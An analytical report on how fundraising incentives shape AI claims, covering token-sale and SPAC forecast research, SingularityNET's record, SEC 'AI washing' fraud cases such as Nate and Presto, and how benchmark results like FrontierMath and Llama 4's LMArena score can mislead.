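They tried to isolate the causal effect of one factor, being listed on an exchange. They estimated that listing raised later employment by 232%, using swings in the price of another cryptocurrency that affected whether a token got listed. This makes claims harder to judge by outcomes, because if access to a market helps a company grow, an exaggerated claim that helps it gain that access may come true partly as a result.

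Many software projects also publish their code on GitHub, a website that records each saved change as a "commit". Gefen, Rabetti and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Washing*, examined thousands of blockchain startups and found that those with 1% more commits raised 0.31% more money. They called the startups in the top quarter for commits "code-producers" and those in the bottom quarter "code-washers", on the theory that code-washers had opened GitHub accounts mainly to impress investors.

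In booming markets, both code-producers and code-washers were more likely to raise money than startups without public code. When information was better, investors could tell the two groups apart. After fundraising, the code-producers tripled their activity, while the code-washers' activity fell. Over the 18 months after listing, a portfolio of code-producers' tokens gained more than 600%, while the code-washers' tokens lost value.

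The label "code-washer" implies a motive that the commit count can't establish. A startup may have few public commits because it keeps its code private, or because its developers are slow. The measure may also miss the most determined cheats, since a startup that padded its record with thousands of trivial changes would land in the top quarter and count as a code-producer. The study does support the claim that investors in a boom reward the appearance of openness without examining it closely. Howell and colleagues likewise found that publishing source code was associated with later success, so appearing open presumably has value because being open does.

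### Revenue projections with a date

Whitepapers seldom contain a forecast that anyone can check against results, but companies that went public through a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) usually published one. A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on a stock exchange and then looks for a private company to merge with. The private company typically shows investors its projected revenue before shareholders vote on the merger.

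Both sides of the deal gain from an optimistic projection. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that it can raise the price paid for the private company, and that the SPAC's sponsors have their pay tied to completing the merger. US law also gave these companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts than it gives companies in an ordinary share offering, which tend to publish no forecasts at all. Stricter liability seems to have led companies to withhold forecasts rather than make them more accurate.

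*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) studied mergers from 2004 to 2021 and found that 80% of the companies gave projections, reaching four years ahead on average. Established public companies rarely publish projections more than one or two years ahead. Of the companies whose later revenue was available, only 35% met or beat their projections.

If companies had published honest middle estimates, about half should have met them. The share that will meet their projections is probably lower than 35%, because many of the mergers were recent and only the early years of their projections had passed. Companies met longer-range projections less often.

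A hit rate counts a company that falls 1% short the same as one that earns nothing, so the team estimated the size of the misses by comparing the projections with the performance of other companies. These included companies that had gone through an ordinary public offering, according to Michigan Ross. The projections were about three times larger than the benchmark, according to the Foster School of Business. The missed projections suggest that this much extra optimism wasn't justified, though companies that merge with SPACs may differ from the others in ways that justify some of it.

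Michael Dambra and colleagues examined 142 SPAC mergers from 2010 to 2020. Manne (2022), in *Investors lose out when investing in 'blank-check' SPACs*, reports that the more growth a company projected, the more of the SPAC's stock investors bought and the less likely the projection was to come true. Part of this would happen even if every company were honest, because the highest of many sincere forecasts is usually too high, but investors still bought more stock when the forecasts were less reliable.

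Projections only a year ahead could be badly wrong too. Among space companies that pitched SPAC mergers in 2021, only Rocket Lab beat its revenue target for the following year, according to SpaceNews. Planet hit its target and Terran Orbital fell 2% short. Investors could check these forecasts soon, but most of the companies completed their mergers in 2021 and so had the money before the forecast year began. The incentive to inflate a forecast depends on whether investors can check it before they pay.

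Concern for their reputations may have restrained some sponsors. Blankespoor and colleagues found that projections missed by smaller percentages when the sponsor was a serial one, meaning it repeatedly set up SPACs. But serial sponsors may also be better at choosing companies, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Applying the results to AGI

The token results apply most directly to AI token projects such as SingularityNET, because these projects sold their tokens in the same kind of market that Momtaz and Howell studied. The results apply much less well to a laboratory whose released models anyone can try.

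The idea that fraudsters plant warning signs to deter careful people applies even less to AI laboratories. The tactic works for someone collecting $500 at a time from strangers, but a laboratory that needs billions has to persuade large funds, which employ people to ask questions, so it can't scare off careful people. An absurd claim about AGI is therefore more suspicious in a token offering than in a venture round, although it may be just as wrong in either.

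The SPAC results are the best guide to dated forecasts. They suggest that companies raising money will make forecasts that are too high, that forecasts further ahead will miss by more, and that the companies with the boldest forecasts will attract the most money and perform worst. Revenue projections by AI companies are the closest parallel, since revenue has an agreed definition and auditors check it. AGI has no agreed definition and no auditors check claims about it, so a company that misses its date can deny that it missed.

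The threefold gap can't be used to correct predicted AGI dates. Suppose a company projects annual revenue growth of 60% and achieves 20%. Its revenue will take about 12.6 years to grow tenfold instead of the expected 4.9, or 2.6 times as long. If it projects 300% and achieves 100%, tenfold growth will take only twice as long as expected. The same exaggeration of growth produces different delays, and nobody knows what growth rate, if any, leads to AGI.

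AGI forecasts also have no equivalent of the first day of token trading, when the market in Momtaz's sample began to correct exaggerated claims. An AI company's shares can trade for years while its AGI forecast stays untested, because the price also reflects sales, competition and interest rates. In Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli's sample, vesting terms required founders and their companies to hold the tokens they kept for an average of 1.1 years, and only 4% of offerings released the money in stages as the project reached its milestones. A lock-up of that length is some evidence of whether founders expect to have a product next year, but almost none of whether they believe in AGI within ten years.

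## What AI token projects promised and what they delivered

In December 2017, SingularityNET sold a token named AGI, after artificial general intelligence. Its team planned an online marketplace where anyone could offer AI services and customers, including other AI programs, would pay for them in tokens. The sale raised $36 million in about a minute, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever?*, and the project's leader, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, called it "the start of the decentralized AGI revolution".

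Statistical studies of token sales mostly measure money, prices and survival. SingularityNET's promises can be checked more closely because some of them had dates and the project's core software is public. Whether the team built what it promised is a separate question from whether people use it, what happened to the token's price, and whether the work brought AGI any nearer.

The team also reported $361 million of interest from a waiting list of more than 20,000 people, about 5,000 of whom remained after identity checks. The $361 million deserves little weight, since joining a waiting list doesn't oblige anyone to pay. The people admitted to the sale spent at most $7,200 each on average.

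Simone Giacomelli, a co-founder, said it was responsible not to take more money. Capping the sale looks like restraint, but the founders also stood to gain if a shortage pushed up the price. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis* (Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky, 2017) reports a planned supply of a billion tokens: 50% for sale, 20% for rewards, 18% for the founders, 8% for the project's foundation and 4% for people who supported the campaign. If half a billion tokens brought in $36 million, the average price was 7.2 cents, and the founders' share, which they would receive gradually, was worth about $13 million on paper. The analysis gives no budget for the money raised.

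### Promises and their dates

Goertzel argued that AI was too narrow, with one program for playing Go and another for driving a car. Ingham reports in *Hanson Robotics* that Goertzel's remedy was to connect such programs, so that a Go program that needed geometry could use a geometry program.

singnet's *SingularityNETのWhite Paperを読み解く* (2017), a Japanese slide deck from shortly before the token sale, explains the network proposed in the whitepaper. Each program would list its services and prices. Other programs could then find it, pay to use it and work with it on each new task. The developers hoped that general intelligence would emerge from a large enough network of these contracts, without anyone designing it.

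The promises due soonest were the most specific. The whitepaper said there would be AI agents on the network "from day one", according to Bitcoin Magazine, and it set July 2018 for a beta version. Ingham reported that the full marketplace would open by the end of 2018. Release 1.0, due that December, would aim for "best-in-the-world functionality" in several AI subsystems, including one that learned grammar from unlabelled text. The foundation's board would run the network at first and hand control to the users once there were enough of them. There was no date for this handover or for AGI.

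Goertzel saw the sale as funding for AGI, writing in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had finally got "some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

### What the team built

The team missed the first deadline. By August 2018 it had released an alpha version with a few AI agents, but no beta. Goertzel conceded that the July deadline had been "a bit too enthusiastic", according to Invest In Blockchain's *SingularityNET News*. He deserves credit for admitting this, though it did him less harm than it would have before the sale.

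SingularityNET delivered part of the plan that buyers had paid for in 2017. The beta opened in early 2019, at least seven months late, which is common for software. According to FF News, it offered image recognition, speech recognition and tools for annotating genes. SingularityNET also published the code for its service registry and payment system.

The claim about world-leading subsystems is harder to check, because singnet's account of it doesn't include a benchmark. SingularityNET faced strong competition from Google, which in October 2018 had released BERT, a model that learned from unlabelled text and set records on a range of language tests. SingularityNET's platform was still in alpha that December.

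For governance, singnet describes a voting formula with two parts. The first rises with the logarithm of a member's tokens, so a million tokens count for only twice as much as a thousand. The second rises with the reputation of the member's AI programs, with a correction that stops people from gaining votes by splitting one program into several. In theory, this would have kept the richest holders from dominating. But singnet doesn't specify how many users would trigger the handover, so the foundation had no fixed point at which it had to give up control. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur's 2025 review of the leading projects, found that token holders voted but the foundation still led on strategy.

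| Promise in 2017 | End of 2018 | End of 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta marketplace by July 2018, full version by the end of that year | Alpha version with a few services | Beta open to anyone using Ethereum | Working marketplace with modest use |
| Control passes from the foundation to users, no date | Foundation in charge | Foundation in charge | Token holders vote, foundation leads |
| One billion tokens in total | One billion | One billion | Limit of two billion, with holders moving to a partner's token |
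| AGI emerges from the network, no date | No | No | No |

### From AGI to ASI

In 2021 the project replaced the AGI token with a new one, AGIX. Coinone's *AGIX digital asset info* (2023), a fact sheet from a Korean exchange, lists a maximum supply of two billion, twice the original total. Someone who owned 1% of the tokens planned in 2017 would own 0.5% once the project had issued all two billion. The sheet also lists a new allocation of 50% to a foundation wallet and 30% to Deep Funding, the project's grant programme. These percentages probably cover only newly issued tokens, since the public had already bought half of the first billion.

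In March 2024 SingularityNET joined two other token projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Fetch.ai builds a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and deal with one another on a user's behalf, and Ocean Protocol runs a marketplace for data. CUDOS, which rents out computing power, joined later. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX token and Ocean Protocol's token could swap them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which the alliance planned to rename ASI. The alliance's description on DEX Screener, a site that tracks token prices, calls it the world's largest open-source initiative dedicated to decentralised AGI.

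Ocean left the alliance in October 2025. It said it needed control over its own token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. It also complained that the alliance was slow and put show ahead of product development, according to *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), which appears to be machine-written. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this.

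The two sides also fought over Ocean's token transfers. The blockchain analysts Bubblemaps traced almost 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, from Ocean to an exchange or a private trading desk, according to Unchained. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, called the transfers unauthorised. Moving tokens to an exchange is usually a step towards selling them, but the transfers don't show whether Ocean had the right to do so.

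Ocean's complaint about "show" is weaker evidence than it would be from a partner with nothing to gain, because Ocean was leaving in a dispute over tokens and needed a respectable reason for going.

### Where the AI runs and who uses it

AI token projects promise decentralised AI, meaning AI that no single company controls. In the strictest sense, the model itself would run on a blockchain, where many computers repeat each calculation and anyone can check the result. This is far too slow and expensive for most AI. Mafrur compares ten AI tokens and finds that for seven, all the computing happens off-chain, on ordinary machines. Two others add some on-chain code or checking. Only one, Cortex, runs AI models on its blockchain, and few people have adopted it.

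On SingularityNET, a developer lists a service in a registry on the blockchain and runs the model on an external server. The customer puts tokens into an escrow contract, makes any number of requests to the server, and settles the bill in a single blockchain transaction. The contract can ensure that the developer gets paid, but it can't verify whether the server ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. To check, the customer would have to rerun the calculation, which defeats the purpose of buying it.

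I don't think keeping the models on private servers makes SingularityNET's claim to be "decentralised" false. It promised an open market with shared rules, and it can still deliver that. But a buyer who took "decentralised" to mean that nobody had to trust the supplier would have been wrong.

Mafrur describes use of SingularityNET and Ocean as modest and says many of their offerings differ little from what people can get elsewhere, often for free. Mafrur also says adoption of SingularityNET is "steadily expanding" but gives no usage figures to reconcile the two statements.

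*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports an early 2026 audit of Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for AI agents. Fetch.ai's documentation listed 204 endpoints, the addresses through which other software can use the platform. Only 29 worked fully with a standard access key, and 15 more needed additional credentials or settings. Many of the newer endpoints returned "not found" errors.

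Fetch.ai may have built more than 14% of its platform, since one older version had been retired and some newer endpoints were running but required authentication. Still, the documentation described some features that customers could not yet use.

Dey and Viradecha also list 62 capabilities that Agentverse lacks, such as managed long-term memory for agents. They compared it with what they think such a platform should offer by 2030, not with what the project had promised. They regard Agentverse as one of the most complete platforms of its kind.

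Counts of Fetch.ai's agents vary widely. The company has advertised 2.7 to 3 million, according to Hayes, while Dey and Viradecha cite a count of just over 36,000 in the platform's registry. The larger figure may include simple marketplace listings. Neither number measures how many agents do useful work, since anyone can register an agent and abandon it.

Goertzel's idea that AI programs would hire one another has held up better than the marketplace built on it. Large companies now use shared protocols for this. More than 150 organisations support Agent2Agent, which Google started, and developers download tools for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol over 110 million times a month. Fetch.ai had its own protocol before either of them, according to Dey and Viradecha, but it has spread much less widely outside its own network. People who dismissed the whole idea as token hype in 2017 were wrong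 about where software was going, but the token was still a poor investment.

### What the price can show

AI tokens rose sharply in price when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, though none of the projects behind them had built it. Studies that Mafrur cites found abnormal returns (gains beyond what the wider market would explain) that peaked above 41% within two weeks. If anything, ChatGPT's success counted against SingularityNET's theory that general ability would come from a market of small programs.

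Prices have also fallen for reasons unrelated to whether Goertzel was right about AI. In September 2026, an attacker obtained signing keys for the bridges that move the alliance's tokens between blockchains and created 900 million counterfeit AGIX, according to Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*. The price of AGIX collapsed. This was a serious security failure, and an awkward one for a project that promotes decentralisation, because whoever held a few keys could create tokens at will.

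A security firm valued 198 million of the attacker's AGIX at $14.4 million, or about 7.3 cents each, almost exactly the average price in the 2017 sale. But there were very few buyers, so the attacker's sales of AGIX and three other counterfeit tokens brought in only about $420,000, and half a billion units of one of them sold for $30. Multiplying a quoted price by the number of tokens can therefore greatly overstate what they are worth, including when a project does it to advertise its size.

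The attacker also stole 8.7 million genuine FET and sold them for about 14 cents each. In October 2025, the FET that Bubblemaps traced from Ocean had been worth about 44 cents each. FET lost roughly two thirds of its value in a year when AI advanced very quickly.

### Goertzel's forecasts

If money had shaped Goertzel's forecasts, they should have become more optimistic once he had tokens to sell. In 2006 he gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, with the condition "if we really, really try". The singularity is when AI sets off runaway technological growth, so AGI would have to come first. He used almost the same title for a book of essays in 2014. At a summit in early 2024 he said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032.

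So his optimism predates the token by at least eleven years. In the eighteen years between the talk and the summit, his predicted date moved 11 to 16 years later. This looks more like a persistent personal bias than a pitch invented for the sale. It also fits a selection effect among founders.

Money may still have influenced Goertzel's forecasts. He was running an AI company, Novamente, well before the token sale, so none of the forecasts here comes from a time when he had nothing to gain. His 2024 forecast put AGI fewer years away than his 2006 forecast did, and the alliance launched within weeks of it. But GPT-4 had come out a year earlier, and many people without tokens had also started predicting earlier dates. A sharper test would compare what he said in the months just before and just after the token sale in December 2017.

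The 2006 forecast is also hard to call a failure. AGI didn't arrive by 2016, but Goertzel could fairly say that nobody had made the effort he asked for. A forecast that depends on effort can double as a request for funding, because the forecaster can tell doubtful investors that their reluctance is the obstacle.

He made one prediction in 2017 that looks good now. *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (Motley, 2017) quotes him warning that if a few companies kept hiring every AI researcher, "eventually human-level AI will come from these big corporations". He offered this as a reason to buy into SingularityNET. By late 2026 the most capable general models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

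## Fraud cases over startups' claims about their AI

Fraud investigators can often find out what a founder knew when making a claim, because they can demand emails, internal messages and bank records. A whitepaper or a token price rarely shows this.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases against people who mislead investors, and the Department of Justice brings criminal ones. Several recent cases concern "AI washing", or overstating the AI in a product or company. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that defends companies in such cases, traces the SEC's AI-washing settlements back to March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled for $225,000 and $175,000. The SEC found that both had claimed to use AI they didn't have.

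### What the government has to show

The government relies on the ordinary rules against securities fraud because no special law covers claims about AI. It must first show that someone made a false statement of fact, or made their other statements misleading by leaving something out. The misstated or omitted fact must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important.

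To prove fraud, the government must also establish the speaker's state of mind. Under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, the SEC must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Carelessness is enough under a separate provision that covers people who obtain money through a false statement. The SEC must show only that its account is more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Unlike investors who sue, neither has to show that anyone relied on the statement and lost money.

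Suppose a founder tells investors that an app completes 95% of orders by itself, when the true figure is 10%. This false claim is material if investors are paying for a business that can grow without hiring more staff. The founder probably committed fraud if they had just received a message giving the true figure, but may only have been careless if they misread a report.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build an app that would complete purchases on any shopping website. The SEC (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by lying about how the app did this. In a presentation to early investors, he described the app as "able to transact online without human intervention".

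In February 2020, an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved "today". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most. He said the lower range excluded problems such as failed credit cards and assumed that Nate's users represented the whole world. The SEC alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. Five weeks after this exchange, the fund invested $4 million.

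Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. That month, according to the SEC, an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

The first fund tested the app before investing by having its employee buy something with it. But the SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders quickly. An investor could see that an order had gone through, but not whether software or a worker had placed it. Nate would have found it much harder to fake several hundred simultaneous orders from accounts it didn't recognise.

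Most of Nate's staff didn't know either. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. A news article in June 2022 questioned whether Nate used AI, the next funding round failed, and the company closed in January 2023.

Prosecutors accept that Saniger had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have sincerely expected the app to work eventually. That expectation wouldn't excuse a false answer about how the app worked "today", but a founder can lie about the present while honestly believing an optimistic forecast.

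No jury has heard these allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and is presumed innocent. As of June 2026, the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November, and the SEC's civil case was just starting. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial rather than settlement, so it may show how far these theories of liability extend.

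### Presto

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The company went public in September 2022 by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company. Investors put in about $55.5 million at the merger and another $9.5 million in May 2023.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto described its speech technology as its own until September 2022, although every unit in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". In fact, the software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. The first version needed a worker for every order, and a later one, which Presto began testing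 in June 2023, needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without "intervention". It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila typed in from start to finish counted as automated. Even by that measure, Presto's own technology averaged 85% when the company finally published the figure in December 2023.

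Some Presto executives saw the problem at the time. One wrote in January 2023 that the company was quoting investors a figure above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. Until then, an analyst who covered the stock did not know how many orders involved people.

The SEC settled the case in January 2025 under the provision that requires only carelessness, along with reporting violations, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement therefore doesn't establish intentional fraud, although the internal messages are strong evidence that executives knew the figures were misleading. Presto had to stop breaking the rules but paid no penalty. *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (Ropes & Gray, 2025) attributes this to the company's poor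 finances and its cooperation. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that Presto had by then sold its assets to a venture capital group, which invested $18 million and kept the business going as Presto Phoenix.

Presto made many of these claims in documents filed with a regulator. The threat of liability evidently didn't keep them accurate, perhaps because nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking its filings.

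### Joonko and other cases about revenue

Joonko said it used AI to match companies with job candidates from underrepresented groups. According to the SEC (2024), its founder, Ilit Raz, falsely told investors that the technology used "seven different AI algorithms". The seven included a standard statistical rule for spotting unusual values, which Joonko did not use and few people would call AI.

But most of the alleged lies were about customers and money. Raz told investors that Joonko had more than 120 companies on its platform, when it had at most 30. She reported revenue of $1.84 million for 2021, when it was no more than $100,000. Board members became suspicious in early 2023 after the chief financial officer refused to show them financial documents. They asked Raz for contracts and bank statements, and she sent forgeries. She admitted forging them when a board member confronted her that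 June.

Raz pleaded guilty to securities fraud in the parallel criminal case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud*, published in September 2026. She faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors say she raised $27 million, while the SEC said at least $21 million. When the SEC (2024) announced its charges, its enforcement director called the scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The newspaper describes the fraud as being about customers and revenue, so her plea probably doesn't settle what Joonko's software could do.

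Other prosecutions of AI founders have had even less to do with AI. In *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*, the Department of Justice alleges that Baba Nadimpalli raised over $40 million while misrepresenting SKAEL's revenue. The department's *Founder Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up Charged With Fraud* alleges that Michael Brackett of Centricity used a false customer list to obtain $500,000 from one investor. Ruscoe (2025), in *Purported AI Co. Founder Gets 2½ Years For Fraud*, reports that the founder of a supposed AI video company received two and a half years in prison for lying about revenue and earlier investments. Founders in any industry could tell much the same lies, although investors excited about AI may have been easier to fool.

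Kubient came closer to lying about the AI itself. It sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements, and it claimed in its share-offering documents that the software prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day, according to Quinn Emanuel.

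### New cases in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC sued Nathan Fuller, a Texas cryptocurrency trader. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that the SEC alleges he took in $12.3 million by promising guaranteed profits from fake AI trading bots. He allegedly offered profits above 100% in as little as 21 days. An investment of $1,000 that doubled every 21 days would grow to about $170 million in a year, so anyone with a calculator could have tested the claim. If the allegations are true, such an obvious clue may serve to put off careful investors, as Phua and colleagues argued about token scams.

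A month earlier, a grand jury in New York had indicted officers of a company that claimed to automate business tasks with AI. Prosecutors allege that the officers made misleading statements about the company's finances, so this case too is more about finances than technology.

### Why AGI forecasts seldom lead to fraud cases

A founder who says that AGI will arrive by 2029 is much safer legally than one who says that an app already works, because the forecast is an opinion about the future. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, if a chief executive tells investors 2029 without disclosing that the company's only internal study gave a date of 2040,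 investors who find the study might have a case.

Forecasts can also rely on false claims about the present. Joonko projected that its recurring revenue would rise from $520,000 at the end of 2020 to more than $2 million a year later. The SEC called the projection false because 2020 revenue had been no more than $100,000 and the company had too few customers to support such growth. A laboratory's AGI forecast would be open to the same objection if it relied on invented test results.

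Congress gave companies more protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbour for "forward-looking statements" covers a forecast if the company labels it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without those warnings, investors who sue must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, and proving recklessness isn't enough.

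But the safe harbour has large gaps. It protects only companies that already file regular public reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings. In 2024 the SEC also closed it to SPACs. It also applies only when investors sue, so the SEC and prosecutors can still bring a case over a forecast.

Anthropic, for example, couldn't rely on the safe harbour while it was private or in its offering in November 2026, but it generally can for forecasts it makes as a listed company. Most of the best-known AGI forecasts came from people at private companies, so the safe harbour can't be the main reason that fraud cases over them are rare. It matters more that an opinion is hard to prove insincere and that there is no agreed definition a court could use to decide whether AGI had arrived.

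Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", which is optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" and Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" would probably qualify. Saniger's figure of 93% to 97% almost certainly would not, because it was a numerical answer to a specific question.

The puffery rule is based on the idea that investors ignore vague enthusiasm, but they may not. Exaggeration helped the token projects that Momtaz studied raise money, though professional investors may be harder to impress than people who bought tokens online. The rule also gives founders a reason to be vague. A laboratory can be sued if it publishes a precise automation rate that is false, but it takes much less risk by promising to transform civilisation.

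### What counts of cases can show

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks shareholder class actions with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 (about 7% of the 225 class actions filed that year) and 12 in the first half of 2025. These suits are accusations, not proven frauds, and some are about matters other than exaggeration, such as undisclosed risks from AI. The counts also mostly miss private startups like Nate and Joonko, because shareholders usually bring class actions after a listed stock falls.

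Government cases are also a poor measure of how common exaggeration is, because officials choose which ones to bring. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC is bringing fewer cases under a policy of "quality over quantity" and concentrating on fraud and manipulation. A drop in AI cases could therefore be due to more honest founders or a more selective SEC.

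The number of founders who lie and are never charged is also unknown. If the government charges ten founders, there are 50 liars if it catches one in five, and 2,000 if it catches one in 200. Guilty pleas like Raz's prove that some founders lied to investors about their present business, but they don't help us choose between those figures. They are even weaker evidence about founders whose AGI forecasts are wrong but sincere.

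Failed companies are also more likely to attract investigators. Nate's investors lost nearly everything, and Joonko went bankrupt. If a founder had claimed 95% automation in 2020 with almost none, then reached 95% two years later, the lie would have been the same as the one alleged against Saniger. But the investors would probably have made money, and few would have had reason to complain.

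## Laboratory announcements checked by independent tests

The SEC alleges that Nate's founder kept engineers on standby so that investors would see a working app. A laboratory gives up that kind of control when it releases a model, because anyone with an account can test the model and compare the results with the announcement. This should make it hard to inflate claims about what a released model can do now, but some announced scores have been far above what outsiders measured, even when the published numbers were accurate.

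### How an accurate score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, but whoever runs it chooses how to word the questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, measured how much scores vary when the setup stays the same. On most tests the standard deviation was between 0.25 and 1.5 points. Changing the prompt, or how much randomness goes into each answer, can move a score by more than that. A company that tries ten prompts and publishes the best result may gain a few points without improving the model.

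The number of attempts can matter much more. A model that solves a certain kind of hacking puzzle one time in five will pass 93% of the time if a pass requires only one success in 12 independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93). OpenAI has reported hacking scores based on 12 attempts, while most of the benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and tests AI models, count a single attempt. A 12-attempt score is a sensible measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a customer who needs the job done first time.

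A company can also enter a specially tuned version of its model, or train on examples that closely resemble the test questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers choosing such examples, which has much the same effect as memorising the answers. Choosing them is easier for a company that has seen the test.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models scored below 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), the public learned only that day that OpenAI had paid for the test.

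Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 when it published this account, after the o3 announcement, so they could not have been used to check o3's 25% score.

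Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It could have told the mathematicians writing FrontierMath's problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. After a contractor complained online, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that "we should have negotiated harder" for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The Decoder reported that this agreement was verbal. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it.

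OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't show that it cheated. A model that had memorised most of the solutions would probably have scored far above 25%. But OpenAI could have used the problems in subtler ways, for example to choose between versions of o3, and the score alone can't rule that out.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched this, according to a news article reposted by BusinessGhana, which also gives several reasons for the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and ran with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI had also used a newer set of 290 problems, while the earlier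 set had 180. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

The higher figure, 25%, misled people who knew the test well. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who works at the European AI Office, recounts asking Epoch AI's lead mathematician about it the next day. Both were shocked, and the mathematician expected o3 to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The writer later decided that they had both read too much into the figure.

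But results soon showed that AI's mathematical ability was more than hype. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board, so the old version had been understating what models could do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI, the only developer with access to part of the test, was not in the lead at that point.

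Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest set, lists only 43 problems. Two are public, so each of the 41 private problems counts for 2.4 percentage points of a score on the private set. The 97.6% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra would correspond to solving 40 of those 41.

### Meta's special version of Llama 4

On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

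When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The launch text, quoted by Willison, attributes this score to "an experimental chat version", which differed from the model people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised entries, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name but hadn't pointed out that the score didn't apply to the public model.

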